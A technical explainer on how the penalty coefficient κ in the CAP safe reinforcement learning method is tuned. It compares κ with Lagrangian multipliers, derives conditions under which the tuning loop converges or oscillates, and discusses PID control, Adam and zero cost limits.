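CAP updates κ by the same rule that the much older Lagrangian method uses to update its Lagrange multiplier, λ. As OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* describes it, the standard Lagrangian method removes the constraint and has the agent maximise J(π) − λJ_c(π). After each round of training, it replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c − C)), where η is a step size, written α in CAP.

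OmniSafe has a class for Lagrange multipliers that lowers the loss −λ(J_c − C) by gradient descent. A plain gradient step adds η(J_c − C) to λ, and the code then clips the result at zero. OmniSafe reuses this class for CAP and passes the multiplier to the planner as κ, the coefficient on uncertainty. The update sets J_c to the mean cost of the logged episodes, while the published algorithm uses the cost of a single episode. A comment in the CAP code incorrectly describes this coefficient as a trade-off between cost and reward, which is the role of λ in a Lagrangian method.

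| | Penalty coefficient κ in CAP | Lagrange multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| What it multiplies | Uncertainty u | Total cost |
| Where it appears | Inside the constraint | In the objective |
| Unit | Cost per unit of u | Reward per unit of cost |
| Effect of a value of zero | Predicted cost must still be within C | The agent ignores cost |
| Role once the model is perfect and u is zero | None | Still needed if the limit holds back reward |

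The two respond differently to the same violation. Suppose two agents use the same model to choose between three plans.

| Plan | Reward | Predicted cost | Total uncertainty | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New gait | 170 | 150 | 10 | 172 |
| Familiar gait | 148 | 148 | 2 | 149 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent uses CAP with κ = 0.1 and the other uses a Lagrangian objective with λ = 0.1, both with a step size of 0.01. The CAP agent accepts the new gait because its inflated cost of 151 is within the cost limit. The Lagrangian agent also picks the new gait, because it scores 170 − 15 = 155 against 133.2 for the familiar gait. Both agents then incur a cost of 172, and both coefficients rise to 0.3.

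In the next episode, the new gait's inflated cost is 153, so the CAP agent rejects it and switches to the familiar gait, which has a real cost of 149. The Lagrangian agent still prefers the new gait, which scores 125 against the familiar gait's 103.6. The two gaits have nearly the same predicted cost, so raising λ lowers their scores by nearly the same amount, and λ would have to exceed 11 before the familiar gait scored higher. Both gaits score below zero long before λ reaches 11. If the model doesn't change, the Lagrangian agent breaks the limit six times, λ reaches 1.3, and the agent stops moving.

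CAP does better here because the uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. Now suppose the new gait's uncertainty is 0.1 instead of 10. Each violation still adds 0.2 to κ. CAP now rules out the familiar gait, which is safe, once κ exceeds 2, after ten violations, but it rules out the new gait only once κ exceeds 20, after a hundred. The Lagrangian agent still stops moving after six violations, because its objective doesn't include u. In practice the model would also learn from the new episodes, which would help both agents.

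The multiplier has another advantage, which is that a higher λ can never raise the cost if the agent finds the best policy each time. Let policy 1, with reward J₁ and cost c₁, be the best at λ₁, and policy 2, with J₂ and c₂, the best at a larger λ₂. Then

J₁ − λ₁c₁ ≥ J₂ − λ₁c₂ and J₂ − λ₂c₂ ≥ J₁ − λ₂c₁.

Adding these gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(c₁ − c₂) ≥ 0, so c₂ is at most c₁. The cost here is the one the agent optimises, so if the agent plans in a model, the result applies only to predicted cost.

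Raising κ can, however, increase the real cost. Suppose one plan has a predicted cost of 140, an uncertainty of 10 and a real cost of 145. Another has less reward, a predicted cost of 148, an uncertainty of 2 and a real cost of 156. At κ = 1, both have an inflated cost of 150, and the planner picks the first for its higher reward. At κ = 1.5, the first plan's inflated cost rises to 155 and exceeds the limit, while the second's rises to 151 and stays within it. The planner switches to the second plan, and the real cost rises from 145 to 156, because the model underestimated that plan's cost by 8 rather than 5 despite its lower uncertainty.

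### Tuning from the size of the prediction error

CAP's feedback is one number per episode, which measures the model's error only indirectly. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) presents a method for ordinary RL, without a cost limit, that tunes a similar coefficient from an estimate of the error itself. The policy learns to pick actions for which a critic, a network, predicts high total future reward, so it exploits the critic's errors much as a planner exploits a model's. The method, Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), trains several critics, averages their predictions, and subtracts a coefficient times the average gap between them. With two critics and a coefficient of 0.5, this equals taking the lower of the two predictions, which is the usual fixed rule.

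GPL estimates the bias by comparing two predictions for a recorded action. Suppose the critics estimate the action's value at 100, and the action earned a reward of 2. For the action the current policy would take next, their estimates average 104 and differ by 4. With a coefficient of 0.5, the penalised value is 104 − 0.5 × 4 = 102. Discounting this by 0.99 and adding the reward gives a second prediction of 102.98. This is 2.98 higher than the first, so GPL raises the coefficient. If the difference were negative, GPL would lower it. This is again integral control, but with a different error signal.

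The comparison assumes that the critic has no systematic bias at recorded actions, because the current policy did not choose them to maximise the critic. The policy does choose its next action that way, so the critic's estimate there can be biased. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that this bias can spread to the estimate at the recorded action, in which case the difference between the two estimates would understate the bias.

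Their cleanest comparison changed only the penalty in an existing algorithm that learns from camera images, and the average score over 12 tasks rose from 545 to 620 after 1.5 million frames. The critic's measured bias also varied between tasks, training stages and even repeated runs of the same task, which supports tuning the coefficient during training.

The same idea could tune κ. The agent would compare the real cost of an episode with the inflated cost that the model predicted for it, and raise κ if the real cost was higher. When the planner uses the entire limit, the inflated cost equals C, so this bias signal is the same as CAP's. The two signals differ when the planner stays below the limit. If the inflated prediction was 130 and the real cost was 150, CAP lowers κ because the cost is 2 below the limit, while the bias signal raises it because the prediction was 20 too low. The bias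 signal would give an earlier warning, but tuning κ with it is only meant to make predictions right on average, so a designer who wants a safety margin would have to add one.

### Tuning by trial

Another option is to try different coefficients and keep the ones that work. In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which one repeatedly picks from a few options and sees only the chosen option's result. At the start of each episode, their method, TOP, picks either a pessimistic setting, which subtracts the critics' disagreement from the predicted value, or a neutral one, which uses the average prediction. The feedback is the change in return since the previous episode. TOP divides this change by the probability of the chosen setting and adds a multiple of the result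 to that setting's weight, so the same change in return produces a larger update for a rarely picked setting.

Over ten runs per task, TOP averaged a return of 13,144 on HalfCheetah and 3,688 on Hopper, compared with 11,170 and 3,392 for the same type of critics with fixed pessimism. The best setting depended on the task, since fixed optimism did better than fixed pessimism on HalfCheetah but worse on Hopper. It also appeared to change during training. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, TOP shifted toward pessimism for the first half of training and toward optimism after that.

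A bandit is a poor fit for a cost limit because it has to keep trying every setting to compare them. For κ, this would mean deliberately running some episodes with little or no penalty. The change in return also doesn't measure safety, and in the speed-limited version of HalfCheetah a higher return usually means a higher cost. CAP doesn't need to try every setting because the sign of J_c − C suggests which way to move κ.

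### A fixed penalty with a tuned multiplier

κ and λ can also work together. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, combine a fixed penalty on disagreement with a multiplier that they tune from observed cost. Their method is model-free and trains five critics that predict future cost. In the policy update, it adds a small multiple of the critics' standard deviation to the estimated cost of an action, rescales the sum, and multiplies it by λ. An elaborate formula from option pricing sets the multiple, but Hou and colleagues show that for fixed settings it reduces to a constant times the standard deviation. With their default settings that constant is about 0.002.

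They tune λ with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds a term for the change in the error. The terms are mislabelled in a similar way to CAP's. The printed formula adds all three terms to the previous λ, so each accumulates over time. The term labelled proportional becomes a sum of past errors, which is CAP's rule. The derivative term adds up to a multiple of the latest error, which is proportional control. The integral term becomes a sum of sums, which can keep pushing λ up well after the cost has fallen below the limit.

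The controller also has a safeguard called anti-windup. Without it, if λ were at zero and the cost stayed below the limit for 50 rounds, a separately stored sum of errors would become very negative. After a violation, that sum would hold λ at zero until new errors had cancelled it out. BCPPO stops adding to the sum when λ is at a boundary and the error would push it past that boundary. CAP's floor has the same effect and is simpler, because κ is itself the running sum. In an ablation on three tasks with five runs each, turning the safeguard off raised the average cost of the worst episodes on all three, from 0.414 to 0.668 on the task with the largest change. The runs varied too much for Hou and colleagues to claim statistical significance.

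Since λ multiplies the penalty as well as the cost, disagreement has no effect when λ is zero. Hou and colleagues confirmed this on four saved policies with λ = 0, where one update with the penalty gave the same network as one without it. In CAP, the limit on predicted cost applies even at κ = 0, and uncertainty has an effect whenever κ is positive, even if the last episode stayed within the limit. In BCPPO, the penalty stops having any effect once the average cost has been low for long enough. On Ant, λ was positive in only 0.1% of the logged updates, so the disagreement penalty can explain very little of the method's result there.

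## When does the tuning loop converge, and when does it oscillate?

The loop settles when the penalty coefficient κ changes slowly compared with how fast the real cost responds, and oscillates when it changes faster. Ma and colleagues don't prove anything about this, since their theorems cover the penalty but not the rule that tunes κ. In their gridworld runs, κ followed an "oscillating" downward trend, which they take as a sign that the feedback works, but it could also mean that the step size was too large. The reported curve is an average over 100 random worlds, so swings that weren't synchronized across worlds would mostly have cancelled out.

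The derivations below for CAP's rule, κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_c − C)), are not from the CAP paper. All but the first assume that cost responds to κ in a simple way, so their thresholds are only rough guides for a real robot.

### A bound on the average cost

Let J_t be the real cost of episode t and κ_t the coefficient the agent used in it. Because of the floor at zero, κ_{t+1} is at least κ_t + α(J_t − C). Adding this up over T episodes and dividing by αT gives

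(J₁ + … + J_T)/T ≤ C + (κ_{T+1} − κ₁)/(αT).

So the average cost can exceed the limit only if κ has risen. If κ grows more slowly than T, the last term shrinks to zero and the long-run average meets the limit, whether or not κ is bounded.

κ stays bounded if there is some value κ_safe such that every episode with κ at or above it costs at most C. Then κ can rise only while it is below κ_safe, so it can pass that value by at most one step. With J_max for the highest possible cost and a start at or below κ_safe, the average cost is at most

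C + (κ_safe − κ₁)/(αT) + (J_max − C)/T.

Suppose the running robot has a cost limit of 152, κ starts at 1, κ_safe is 5, and J_max is 344, the final cost of the planner without a constraint. After 100 episodes with α = 0.01, the average cost is at most 5.9 above the limit. With α = 0.001, it is at most 41.9 above the limit, because κ takes longer to reach a safe value. If the cost needs K more episodes to fall after κ passes κ_safe, the last term of the bound becomes K + 1 times as large. With K = 10 and α = 0.01, the average cost is at most 25.1 above the limit.

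κ_safe plausibly exists on HalfCheetah, where a fixed κ of 10 left the robot almost motionless. Its existence is still an assumption, which fails when raising κ does not lower the real cost. This is one way κ can grow without bound.

Even when the assumption holds, the bound does little to limit the cost of single episodes. If the cost alternates between 52 and 252, the average meets the limit of 152, but half of the episodes exceed it by 100. A robot that breaks at a cost of 200 would break in those episodes.

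### The same argument in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, puts a set of plausible outcomes around each prediction. Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), adjust the method online, widening the sets when an outcome falls outside and narrowing them when it falls inside. Their guarantee holds under arbitrary changes in the data, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that it is weaker, because the sets reach their target coverage only on average over the stream.

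*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) adjusts decisions rather than predictions, by tuning a variable that sets how cautious a decision-maker is. It proves bounds on the average loss after finitely many steps. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) restates the rule, which adds η(ε − loss) to the variable at each step, where ε is the target loss and η the step size. A lower value means more caution, so reversing the variable's sign gives CAP's rule without the floor.

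The theorem holds for any sequence of predictions and outcomes. It requires an "eventually safe" controller, meaning that some sufficiently cautious setting brings the loss down to the target within a fixed number of steps. This condition is the counterpart of κ_safe with a delay of K episodes. If someone showed that CAP's planner meets it, the theorem would cover CAP's average cost, rescaled to a loss between 0 and 1, but would not rule out the alternation between 52 and 252.

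One remedy is to base the update on something other than the average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) tunes a Lagrange multiplier using the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of recent episode costs, which is the average of the worst fraction. In the alternating example, the CVaR of the worst half is 252, so the error is +100 at every update and the multiplier keeps increasing until even the bad episodes are within the limit. This adds some delay, since a bad episode counts until it leaves the window of recent episodes.

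### If the cost responds at once

Suppose the real cost falls in a straight line as κ rises, by g per unit, and meets the limit at some value κ*. Then the error e_t = J_t − C equals −g(κ_t − κ*), and putting this into the update (without the floor) gives

e_{t+1} = (1 − αg) e_t.

Everything now depends on the loop gain αg. The table starts from a cost of 20 above the limit.

| Loop gain αg | Error in episodes 1 to 5 | Behaviour |
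|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20, +10, +5, +2.5, +1.25 | shrinks steadily |
| 1 | +20, 0, 0, 0, 0 | gone after one update |
| 1.5 | +20, −10, +5, −2.5, +1.25 | shrinks, alternating in sign |
| 2 | +20, −20, +20, −20, +20 | alternates forever |
| 2.5 | +20, −30, +45, −67.5, +101 | diverges |

Real costs can't diverge, because κ has a floor and costs have a limited range. Instead, the loop settles into a cycle. For example, if the robot's cost is 202 − 50κ, which meets the limit of 152 at κ = 1, and α is 0.05, the loop gain is 2.5. Starting at κ = 0.6, the costs are 172, 122, 197, 84.5, 202, 77, 202, 77 and so on. Once the cost first reaches 202, κ alternates between 0 and 2.5, and every other episode exceeds the limit by 50. The long-run average cost is 139.5, so the average-cost bound holds throughout.

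The designer needs a rough value of g to choose α, and the agent can often estimate it from its own plans. If the planner uses the whole limit C, its predicted cost is C − κU, where U is the total uncertainty along the plan. If the model underestimates the cost by b, the real cost is C − κU + b. If U and b barely change with κ, g is about U. A plan with a total uncertainty of 10 then has a loop gain of 1 at α = 0.1, and setting α to 0.5/U would keep the gain near 0.5. This estimate is crude because a planner can switch abruptly between plans, and U changes as the agent learns.

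The published HalfCheetah results give another rough estimate of the loop gain. The final cost was 198.1 with κ fixed at 0 and 5.4 with κ fixed at 10, so it fell by an average of about 19 per unit of κ. With the published step size of 0.1, the plain rule would have a loop gain of about 1.9, just below the point where it stops converging. The slope is probably steeper at small κ, since the cost was already close to its minimum at κ = 10. The actual gain was different and probably varied during training, because Adam rescales each step.

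A designer who doesn't know g can tune a margin m below the cost limit C instead of tuning κ. If the planner must keep the predicted cost below C − m, the real cost is C − m + b. Raising m by 1 lowers the cost by 1, in any task and any units, so g is 1 and any α below 1 settles steadily. The average-cost bound still holds with m in place of κ. Adaptive constraint tightening, a related technique from stochastic model predictive control (which plans over a short horizon under random disturbances), adjusts a safety margin based on the violations that occur in operation. But a margin tightens the limit equally for familiar and unfamiliar plans, so it loses the main advantage of an uncertainty penalty.

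### If the cost lags behind

Often the cost does not respond fully within one episode. A policy that improves by small gradient steps needs several rounds to adapt to a new coefficient. Suppose that the cost closes only a fraction ρ of the gap to its new level in each episode:

e_{t+1} = (1 − ρ) e_t − ρg(κ_t − κ*).

Subtracting this equation from the same equation one episode later removes κ* and leaves

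e_{t+2} = (2 − ρ) e_{t+1} − (1 − ρ + ραg) e_t.

Trying e_t = zᵗ turns this into a quadratic equation with the solutions

z = ½ [ 2 − ρ ± √(ρ² − 4ραg) ].

If αg is at most ρ/4, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error settles without oscillating. Above ρ/4, the error oscillates because the solutions are complex. Their squared magnitude is 1 − ρ + ραg, so the oscillation dies out if αg is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

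For ρ = 0.2 and g = 1, the three cases look like this:

| α | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | settles without oscillation; the error eventually halves every 12 episodes |
| 0.4 | oscillates with a period of about 22 episodes, shrinking by 6% per episode |
| 1.2 | oscillates with a period of about 13 episodes, growing by 2% per episode |

The oscillation arises because κ keeps adding up positive errors for as long as the cost is above the limit. If the α = 0.4 case starts with the cost 20 above the limit and κ 20 below the value it needs, κ*, the cost stays above the limit for seven episodes and κ rises in each. When the cost drops below the limit in episode 8, κ is at its peak, 18.5 above κ*. It then takes many episodes of low cost to bring κ down. By the time the cost rises above the limit again in episode 19, κ is 9.2 too low, and the cycle repeats at about a quarter of its original size.

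κ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed this 90-degree shift between cost and Lagrange multiplier in training runs and recognised it as a sign of a badly tuned integral controller.

The threshold of 1 for growth depends on a detail of timing. In the equation above, the cost of episode t + 1 responds to κ_t, although by then the agent has already updated κ to κ_{t+1}. CAP plans each episode with the updated value, which removes one episode of delay. Replacing κ_t with κ_{t+1} in the lagged equation barely changes where oscillation begins (at 0.056 instead of 0.05 for ρ = 0.2), but growth now starts only at

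αg = (4 − 2ρ)/ρ,

which is 18 for ρ = 0.2. Below that, oscillations shrink by about 11% per episode, including those at α = 1.2. With ρ = 1 the formula gives 2, as it should, since the cost then responds at once.

CAP's planner also runs a new search with the current κ, so ρ is probably close to 1 and the immediate model describes CAP better than the lagged one. The extra delay matters more for an implementation that updates κ from an average over past episodes, or that trains the next policy before the latest cost is available.

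### Avoiding oscillation is not the same as avoiding violations

Whether the smaller step size is safer depends on where κ starts, even though α = 0.04 settles smoothly and α = 0.4 doesn't. The table shows the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, summed over all episodes, for the lagged model with its extra delay. The last row includes a proportional term, explained below.

| Setting (ρ = 0.2, g = 1) | Cost starts 20 above the limit | Cost starts 20 below the limit |
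|---|---|---|
| α = 0.04 | 500 | 0 |
| α = 0.4 | 142 | 92 |
| α = 0.4 with a proportional term of K = 2 | 58 | 8 |

From an unsafe start, the smooth loop brings the cost down toward the limit but never reaches it. After 20 updates, the cost is still 9.8 above the limit. The oscillating loop causes less than a third as much harm because it gets the cost below the limit within seven episodes, even though the cost later exceeds the limit again.

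When κ starts high, the order reverses. The smooth loop approaches the cost limit from below and never exceeds it, while the oscillating loop lowers κ too far and then exceeds the limit by up to 9.9. A small step size therefore works well with a high starting κ, like the one CAP searches for in the gridworld, and badly with a low one. Combining a small step size with a high starting κ reduces reward, however, because the agent spends many episodes well below the limit.

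### What a proportional term adds

With a proportional term of strength K, CAP's update becomes

κ_{t+1} = κ_t + α e_t + K(e_t − e_{t−1}).

When the cost is still above the limit but has dropped a lot since the last episode, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first. κ then decreases before the cost reaches the limit.

In the lagged model, let i_t be the integral part of κ minus κ*. The error follows

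e_{t+1} = (1 − ρ) e_t − ρg(i_t + K e_t),

and the same steps as before give no oscillation once ρ(1 + gK)² exceeds 4αg. Growing oscillations now need a loop gain above 1 + gK instead of 1. For α = 0.4, any K above 1.83 is enough to remove the oscillation. With K = 2 the error eventually shrinks by 20% per episode, compared with 6% without the term. From the unsafe start, the cost is above the limit for six episodes and then stays below it.

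A larger K is not always better. In this example, a K above 4.4 adds a component to the error that changes sign every episode, and above 9.2 that component grows. The proportional term also passes any noise in the latest cost directly into κ.

A derivative term responds to the change in cost from one episode to the next, so it can raise the coefficient while the cost is still within the limit but rising. Stooke and colleagues make this term one-sided, so it opposes increases in cost but not decreases. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, it removed the overshoot that remained under both integral and proportional-integral control.

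OmniSafe implements this controller for Lagrange multipliers. It smooths the proportional and derivative terms over time, keeps the integral from falling below zero and usually caps the multiplier. Its documentation gives a formula that, like BCPPO's, adds the three terms to the previous multiplier, but the code correctly computes the multiplier afresh from those terms. The code starts its record of past costs at zero, so the first measured costs count as an increase in the derivative term. If the code is reused for κ with a large derivative gain, κ will probably jump at the start.

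### Momentum works in the opposite direction

Many optimisers speed up ordinary training with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) prove that the common form of momentum is equivalent to a controller with a negative proportional term, applied to a running average of the error. With the usual β = 0.9 and step size α, the integral gain is 10α and the proportional gain is −90α. This controller raises the multiplier more strongly when the violation is already shrinking.

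The immediate-response model shows how large the effect can be. With momentum, the distance x_t = κ_t − κ* follows

x_{t+1} = (1 + β − αg) x_t − β x_{t−1},

which oscillates as soon as αg exceeds (1 − √β)². For β = 0.9 this is 0.0026. At a loop gain of 0.1, the plain rule settles without any overshoot, while the rule with momentum swings with a period of about 20 episodes and loses only 5% of its size per episode.

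This matters for CAP because it tunes κ with Adam, which has built-in momentum, normally with β = 0.9. The figures don't carry over exactly, since Adam also rescales its steps, but a 100-episode HalfCheetah run would fit only a few such cycles. Anyone tuning κ can easily turn the momentum off as a precaution.

Sohrabi and colleagues tested their own controller, which adds a proportional term, in two experiments outside reinforcement learning. The first compared it with Adam, plain gradient ascent and several forms of momentum on a small classification problem with 70 constraints, using the best settings for each method from a grid search. Only their controller converged to the correct multipliers, and larger proportional gains widened the range of step sizes that worked. In the second, they trained an image classifier that could keep at most 30% of certain network connections. Plain gradient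 ascent overshot by 13.9 percentage points and lost accuracy as a result, while their controller ended within 0.2 points of the limit.

### What the convergence proofs cover

The theory closest to the lagged model concerns Lagrange multipliers. Stooke and colleagues treat the policy parameters and the multiplier as changing continuously in time, under an equality constraint. The parameters then move like a weight on a spring with friction. Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that such a system converges if the friction is positive in every direction. Adding a proportional term to the multiplier update increases friction in the direction that changes the constraint and never reduces it in any other. Stooke and colleagues leave a more rigorous analysis, including how to choose the gains, to future work.

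Sohrabi and colleagues work out the simplest case completely. It has one variable, a quadratic objective with curvature h and a linear constraint with slope a. With integral gain α and proportional gain K, there is no oscillation if

(h + Ka²)² ≥ 4αa².

This is the same condition as in the lagged model. In their system, the variable closes its gap at rate h, so h corresponds to ρ. Raising the multiplier by 1 eventually lowers the constraint value by a²/h, so a²/h corresponds to g. Substituting these gives ρ(1 + gK)² ≥ 4αg.

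In continuous time, a large step size never makes the oscillation grow as long as the friction is positive. When updates happen in separate episodes, the oscillation grows if the loop gain exceeds a threshold, and an extra episode of delay makes that threshold much lower. A designer who relied only on the continuous analysis could therefore choose too large a step size.

They also conclude that the plain update can't reach critical damping, the fastest approach without oscillation. In their example, with h = 1, a = −1 and α = 1, critical damping requires K = 1. But their conclusion depends on that step size. With α = 0.25, the plain update is also critically damped, although it converges more slowly.

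If the curvature h is zero, no step size makes the plain update converge. The friction is also zero, so the update cycles forever in continuous time. This case is relevant to CMDPs. Ma and colleagues, for example, solve their gridworld as a linear program, in which reward and cost are linear in how often the policy visits each state and action. The Lagrangian therefore has no curvature in these variables. The average over a run can then approach the solution while the current policy keeps circling it. Convergence of the current policy, called last-iterate convergence, is a stronger property, and it is the one that matters for a robot that runs one policy at a time. For a linear problem like this, a large enough proportional term makes the continuous system converge.

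Other proofs avoid oscillation by assuming that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that the convergence results of Tessler and colleagues (2018) and Paternain and colleagues (2019) rely on this assumption. In the lagged model, this means keeping αg well below ρ. The agent may then go through many policies that break the limit before the multiplier is large enough, as with the unsafe start, which led to 500 units of excess cost.

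These results don't apply directly to κ because they all concern a weight on cost in the objective. Sohrabi and colleagues' control argument also assumes that raising this weight lowers the violation, but raising κ can increase the real cost, as in the earlier example with two plans. The loop then moves κ in the wrong direction until the planner switches again.

### Do better controllers help in training runs?

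Stooke and colleagues tested their controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The plain multiplier update produced oscillations or a slowly fading overshoot in most tasks. On four tasks, with four runs per setting, adding a proportional term reduced the total excess cost over a wide range of integral gains and kept the reward high for most of them.

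One of their findings seems to contradict the lagged model. With no proportional term, raising the integral gain made the cost oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The conditions at the start of training may explain much of this. An untrained robot may run into few hazards, so the cost is acceptable at first even though the multiplier is too low. The upward pressure on cost then builds as the robot learns to pursue reward.

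When the lagged model without the extra delay starts with the cost exactly at the limit and κ 20 too low, the cost peaks at 15.5 above the limit for α = 0.04, 9.3 for α = 0.4 and 6.5 for α = 1.2 (again with ρ = 0.2 and g = 1). With a larger α, the loop responds to the rising cost earlier, and its oscillations are also shorter. Noise in the measured cost could hide the small oscillations that remain.

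At the highest gains, the multiplier jumped between its extremes from one iteration to the next, and the final reward fell. The cost curve can therefore be smooth while the coefficient is unstable, so κ is worth logging along with the cost.

Later comparisons are less favourable to adding proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference from a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. When a simulated car had to drive to a goal, the average cost was 13.7 with the extra terms and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile of cost was 83 with them and 64 without. The plain multiplier ran on a different policy-learning algorithm, TRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra terms.

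Keswani and colleagues include baselines that combine each kind of multiplier with each of two standard learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC. The cost limit is 25.

| Task | TD3, plain | TD3, PID | SAC, plain | SAC, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 23.9 | 40.5 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 13.8 | 44.6 | 7.2 | 12.4 |

With TD3, the PID controller exceeded the cost limit on both tasks, while the plain update stayed within it. With SAC, both updates stayed within the limit, and the PID controller had the lower cost on one task and the higher cost on the other. On Ant, TD3 with PID also earned almost twice the reward of the plain version, which is consistent with its higher cost. These are baselines in a paper about another method, and poorly chosen gains could account for the failures. In the lagged model, the right gains depend on how quickly the underlying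 algorithm changes its policy, so gains that work with SAC could fail with TD3.

Hou and colleagues use a multiplier with all three terms and a safeguard against wind-up, but they state that their theoretical results do not establish convergence. A designer who wants to add such terms to CAP therefore has no published gains for κ to start from. Measuring in simulation how the cost responds to a small change in κ would at least give estimates of g and ρ.

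## Which features of learning make the tuned coefficient stick, drift or run away?

With a cost limit of zero, κ sticks because the update can only raise it. It drifts when the uncertainty u and the model's error shrink at different rates. It can run away when violations happen where the models agree, or when no plan can meet the limit. The response models in the previous section do not cover these cases because they assume that each unit of κ lowers the cost by the same amount g and that one episode shows the expected cost exactly.

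Ma and colleagues discuss how κ changes during training only for their gridworld, so most of these patterns are inferred from the update rule, not observed in published runs.

| Path of κ | Likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rises and never falls | Cost limit of zero | Update rule |
| Climbs early, then goes flat although violations continue | Adam | Adam's formula |
| Jumps, then declines slowly | Rare, very costly episodes | Update rule |
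| Drifts while the cost stays near the limit | u and the model's error shrink at different rates | Linear model; a downward drift observed in the gridworld |
| Rises while violations continue at low u | Models that agree and are wrong | Update rule; related experiment with fixed weights |
| Stays high while the cost is far below the limit | Too little exploration | Update rule; similar behaviour observed at a fixed κ of 10 |
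| Rises faster and faster with no feasible plan | A limit that no plan can meet | Update rule |

### A zero limit turns the update into a ratchet

In CAP's racing task, the cost is the number of steps with a skid and the limit is zero. The cost can't be negative, so J_c − C is never negative either, and the plain rule gives

κ after T episodes = κ₁ + α × (all skids so far).

An episode without skids leaves κ unchanged. With the published step size of 0.01, an episode with 159.3 skids, the average for random driving, would raise κ from 0.1 to 1.69.

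Adam can't lower κ here either, because it averages errors that are never negative. OmniSafe's update code has no term that lowers κ, unless the chosen optimiser applies its own decay. OmniSafe also has an optional upper bound on κ, but it is off by default.

A zero limit causes a second problem when the cost is continuous. The inflated cost c + κu can only be zero if κu is zero, so any positive κ makes every plan with some uncertainty infeasible. From the first episode onward, the planner therefore ignores reward. CAP's racing task avoids this because its inflated cost is 1 if the skid score plus the penalty passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

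The Lagrange multiplier λ has the same ratchet, and the results for it fit the prediction. Ma and colleagues also ran PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that tunes λ, on the racing task, and the car ended up standing still and earning a negative return. They don't report λ, so the ratchet is a plausible but unproven cause.

A rising multiplier doesn't guarantee zero cost either. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) trained PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, another safe RL method, in Safety Gym. With a cost limit of 0.5, the average cost fell to 0.5, but with a limit of zero, both methods still had violations after training converged. Negative limits eliminated CPO's violations but greatly reduced its reward, and they made no real difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

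A small positive limit lets κ fall again slowly. With a limit of 0.5 skids and α = 0.01, an episode with 20 skids raises κ by 0.195, and each clean episode lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 39 clean episodes to reverse the increase. The designer also has to accept an average of about 0.5 skids per episode, because that is now the loop's target. A cost that also counts near misses may work better. When He and colleagues added a cost for every step that brought the agent closer to a hazard, PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with good reward, although CPO lost much of its reward.

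### Adam changes what the size of a violation means

Adam divides a running average of recent errors by the root mean square of past errors. On the first update the two are equal in size, so κ moves by the step size. On HalfCheetah, where the step size is 0.1, a first episode that is 2 above the limit and one that is 200 above it both raise κ by 0.1. The plain rule would raise it by 0.2 in the first case and 20 in the second.

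Adam's later steps depend on earlier errors. With its usual settings, the average in the numerator covers about ten episodes and the average in the denominator covers about a thousand. CAP's runs last 100 or 200 episodes, so the denominator is close to a plain average over the whole run, and large early errors make all later steps small.

Suppose the racing car skids 100 times per episode for 20 episodes and then averages 0.4 skids per episode. With Adam, κ rises from 0.1 to about 0.4 by episode 50, then by only about 0.02 over the next 150 episodes. Under the plain rule, it would end near 21. Adam's much slower increase may be why CAP still learned to drive. But by then κ has nearly stopped responding to violations, and its flat curve is easy to mistake for convergence.

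The bound on average cost also fails with Adam. Suppose κ starts at 2, and training runs ten episodes at 1 below the limit, one at 100 above it and ten exactly at it. The average cost is then 4.3 above the limit. The plain rule with α = 0.1 would raise κ to 11, but Adam lowers it to 1.32, because its denominator was small during the first ten episodes and each small error therefore moved κ by a full step. If the typical size of the errors stabilizes, Adam's steps become roughly proportional to the error, and the bound holds approximately from then on.

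Adam also weakens the effect of flooring κ at zero. Under the plain rule, κ rises after the first violation because the floor discards old slack, but Adam's running average keeps that slack. If the cost has been 20 below the limit for a long time and then jumps to 50 above it, the average goes from −20 to −13, −6.7, −1.0 and then +4.1, so four violating episodes in a row run with no penalty.

A simpler way to avoid large steps is to keep the plain rule and limit only its downward steps. κ is then never lower than the plain update would make it from the same starting point, so the inequality behind the average-cost bound still holds. The limit also prevents the robot that falls over and incurs almost no cost from losing its whole penalty in one update. However, an oversized κ takes longer to come down.

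### One episode is a noisy measurement

The constraint limits the expected cost, but on its larger tasks CAP updates κ from the cost of a single episode. Suppose that cost varies around its expectation with standard deviation s, and the expectation responds immediately and linearly to κ. The variation then affects the policy through κ, so the expected cost fluctuates around the limit with standard deviation s√(αg/(2 − αg)).

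| Loop gain αg | Fluctuation of the expected cost | Episodes to halve an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 s | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 s | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 s | 69 |

A gain of 1, which removes an error in one update when there is no noise, is a poor choice here because it passes on all the noise. At any gain, the fluctuation is centred on the limit, so about half of the policies are slightly infeasible. For most of them to be feasible, the update needs a target below C.

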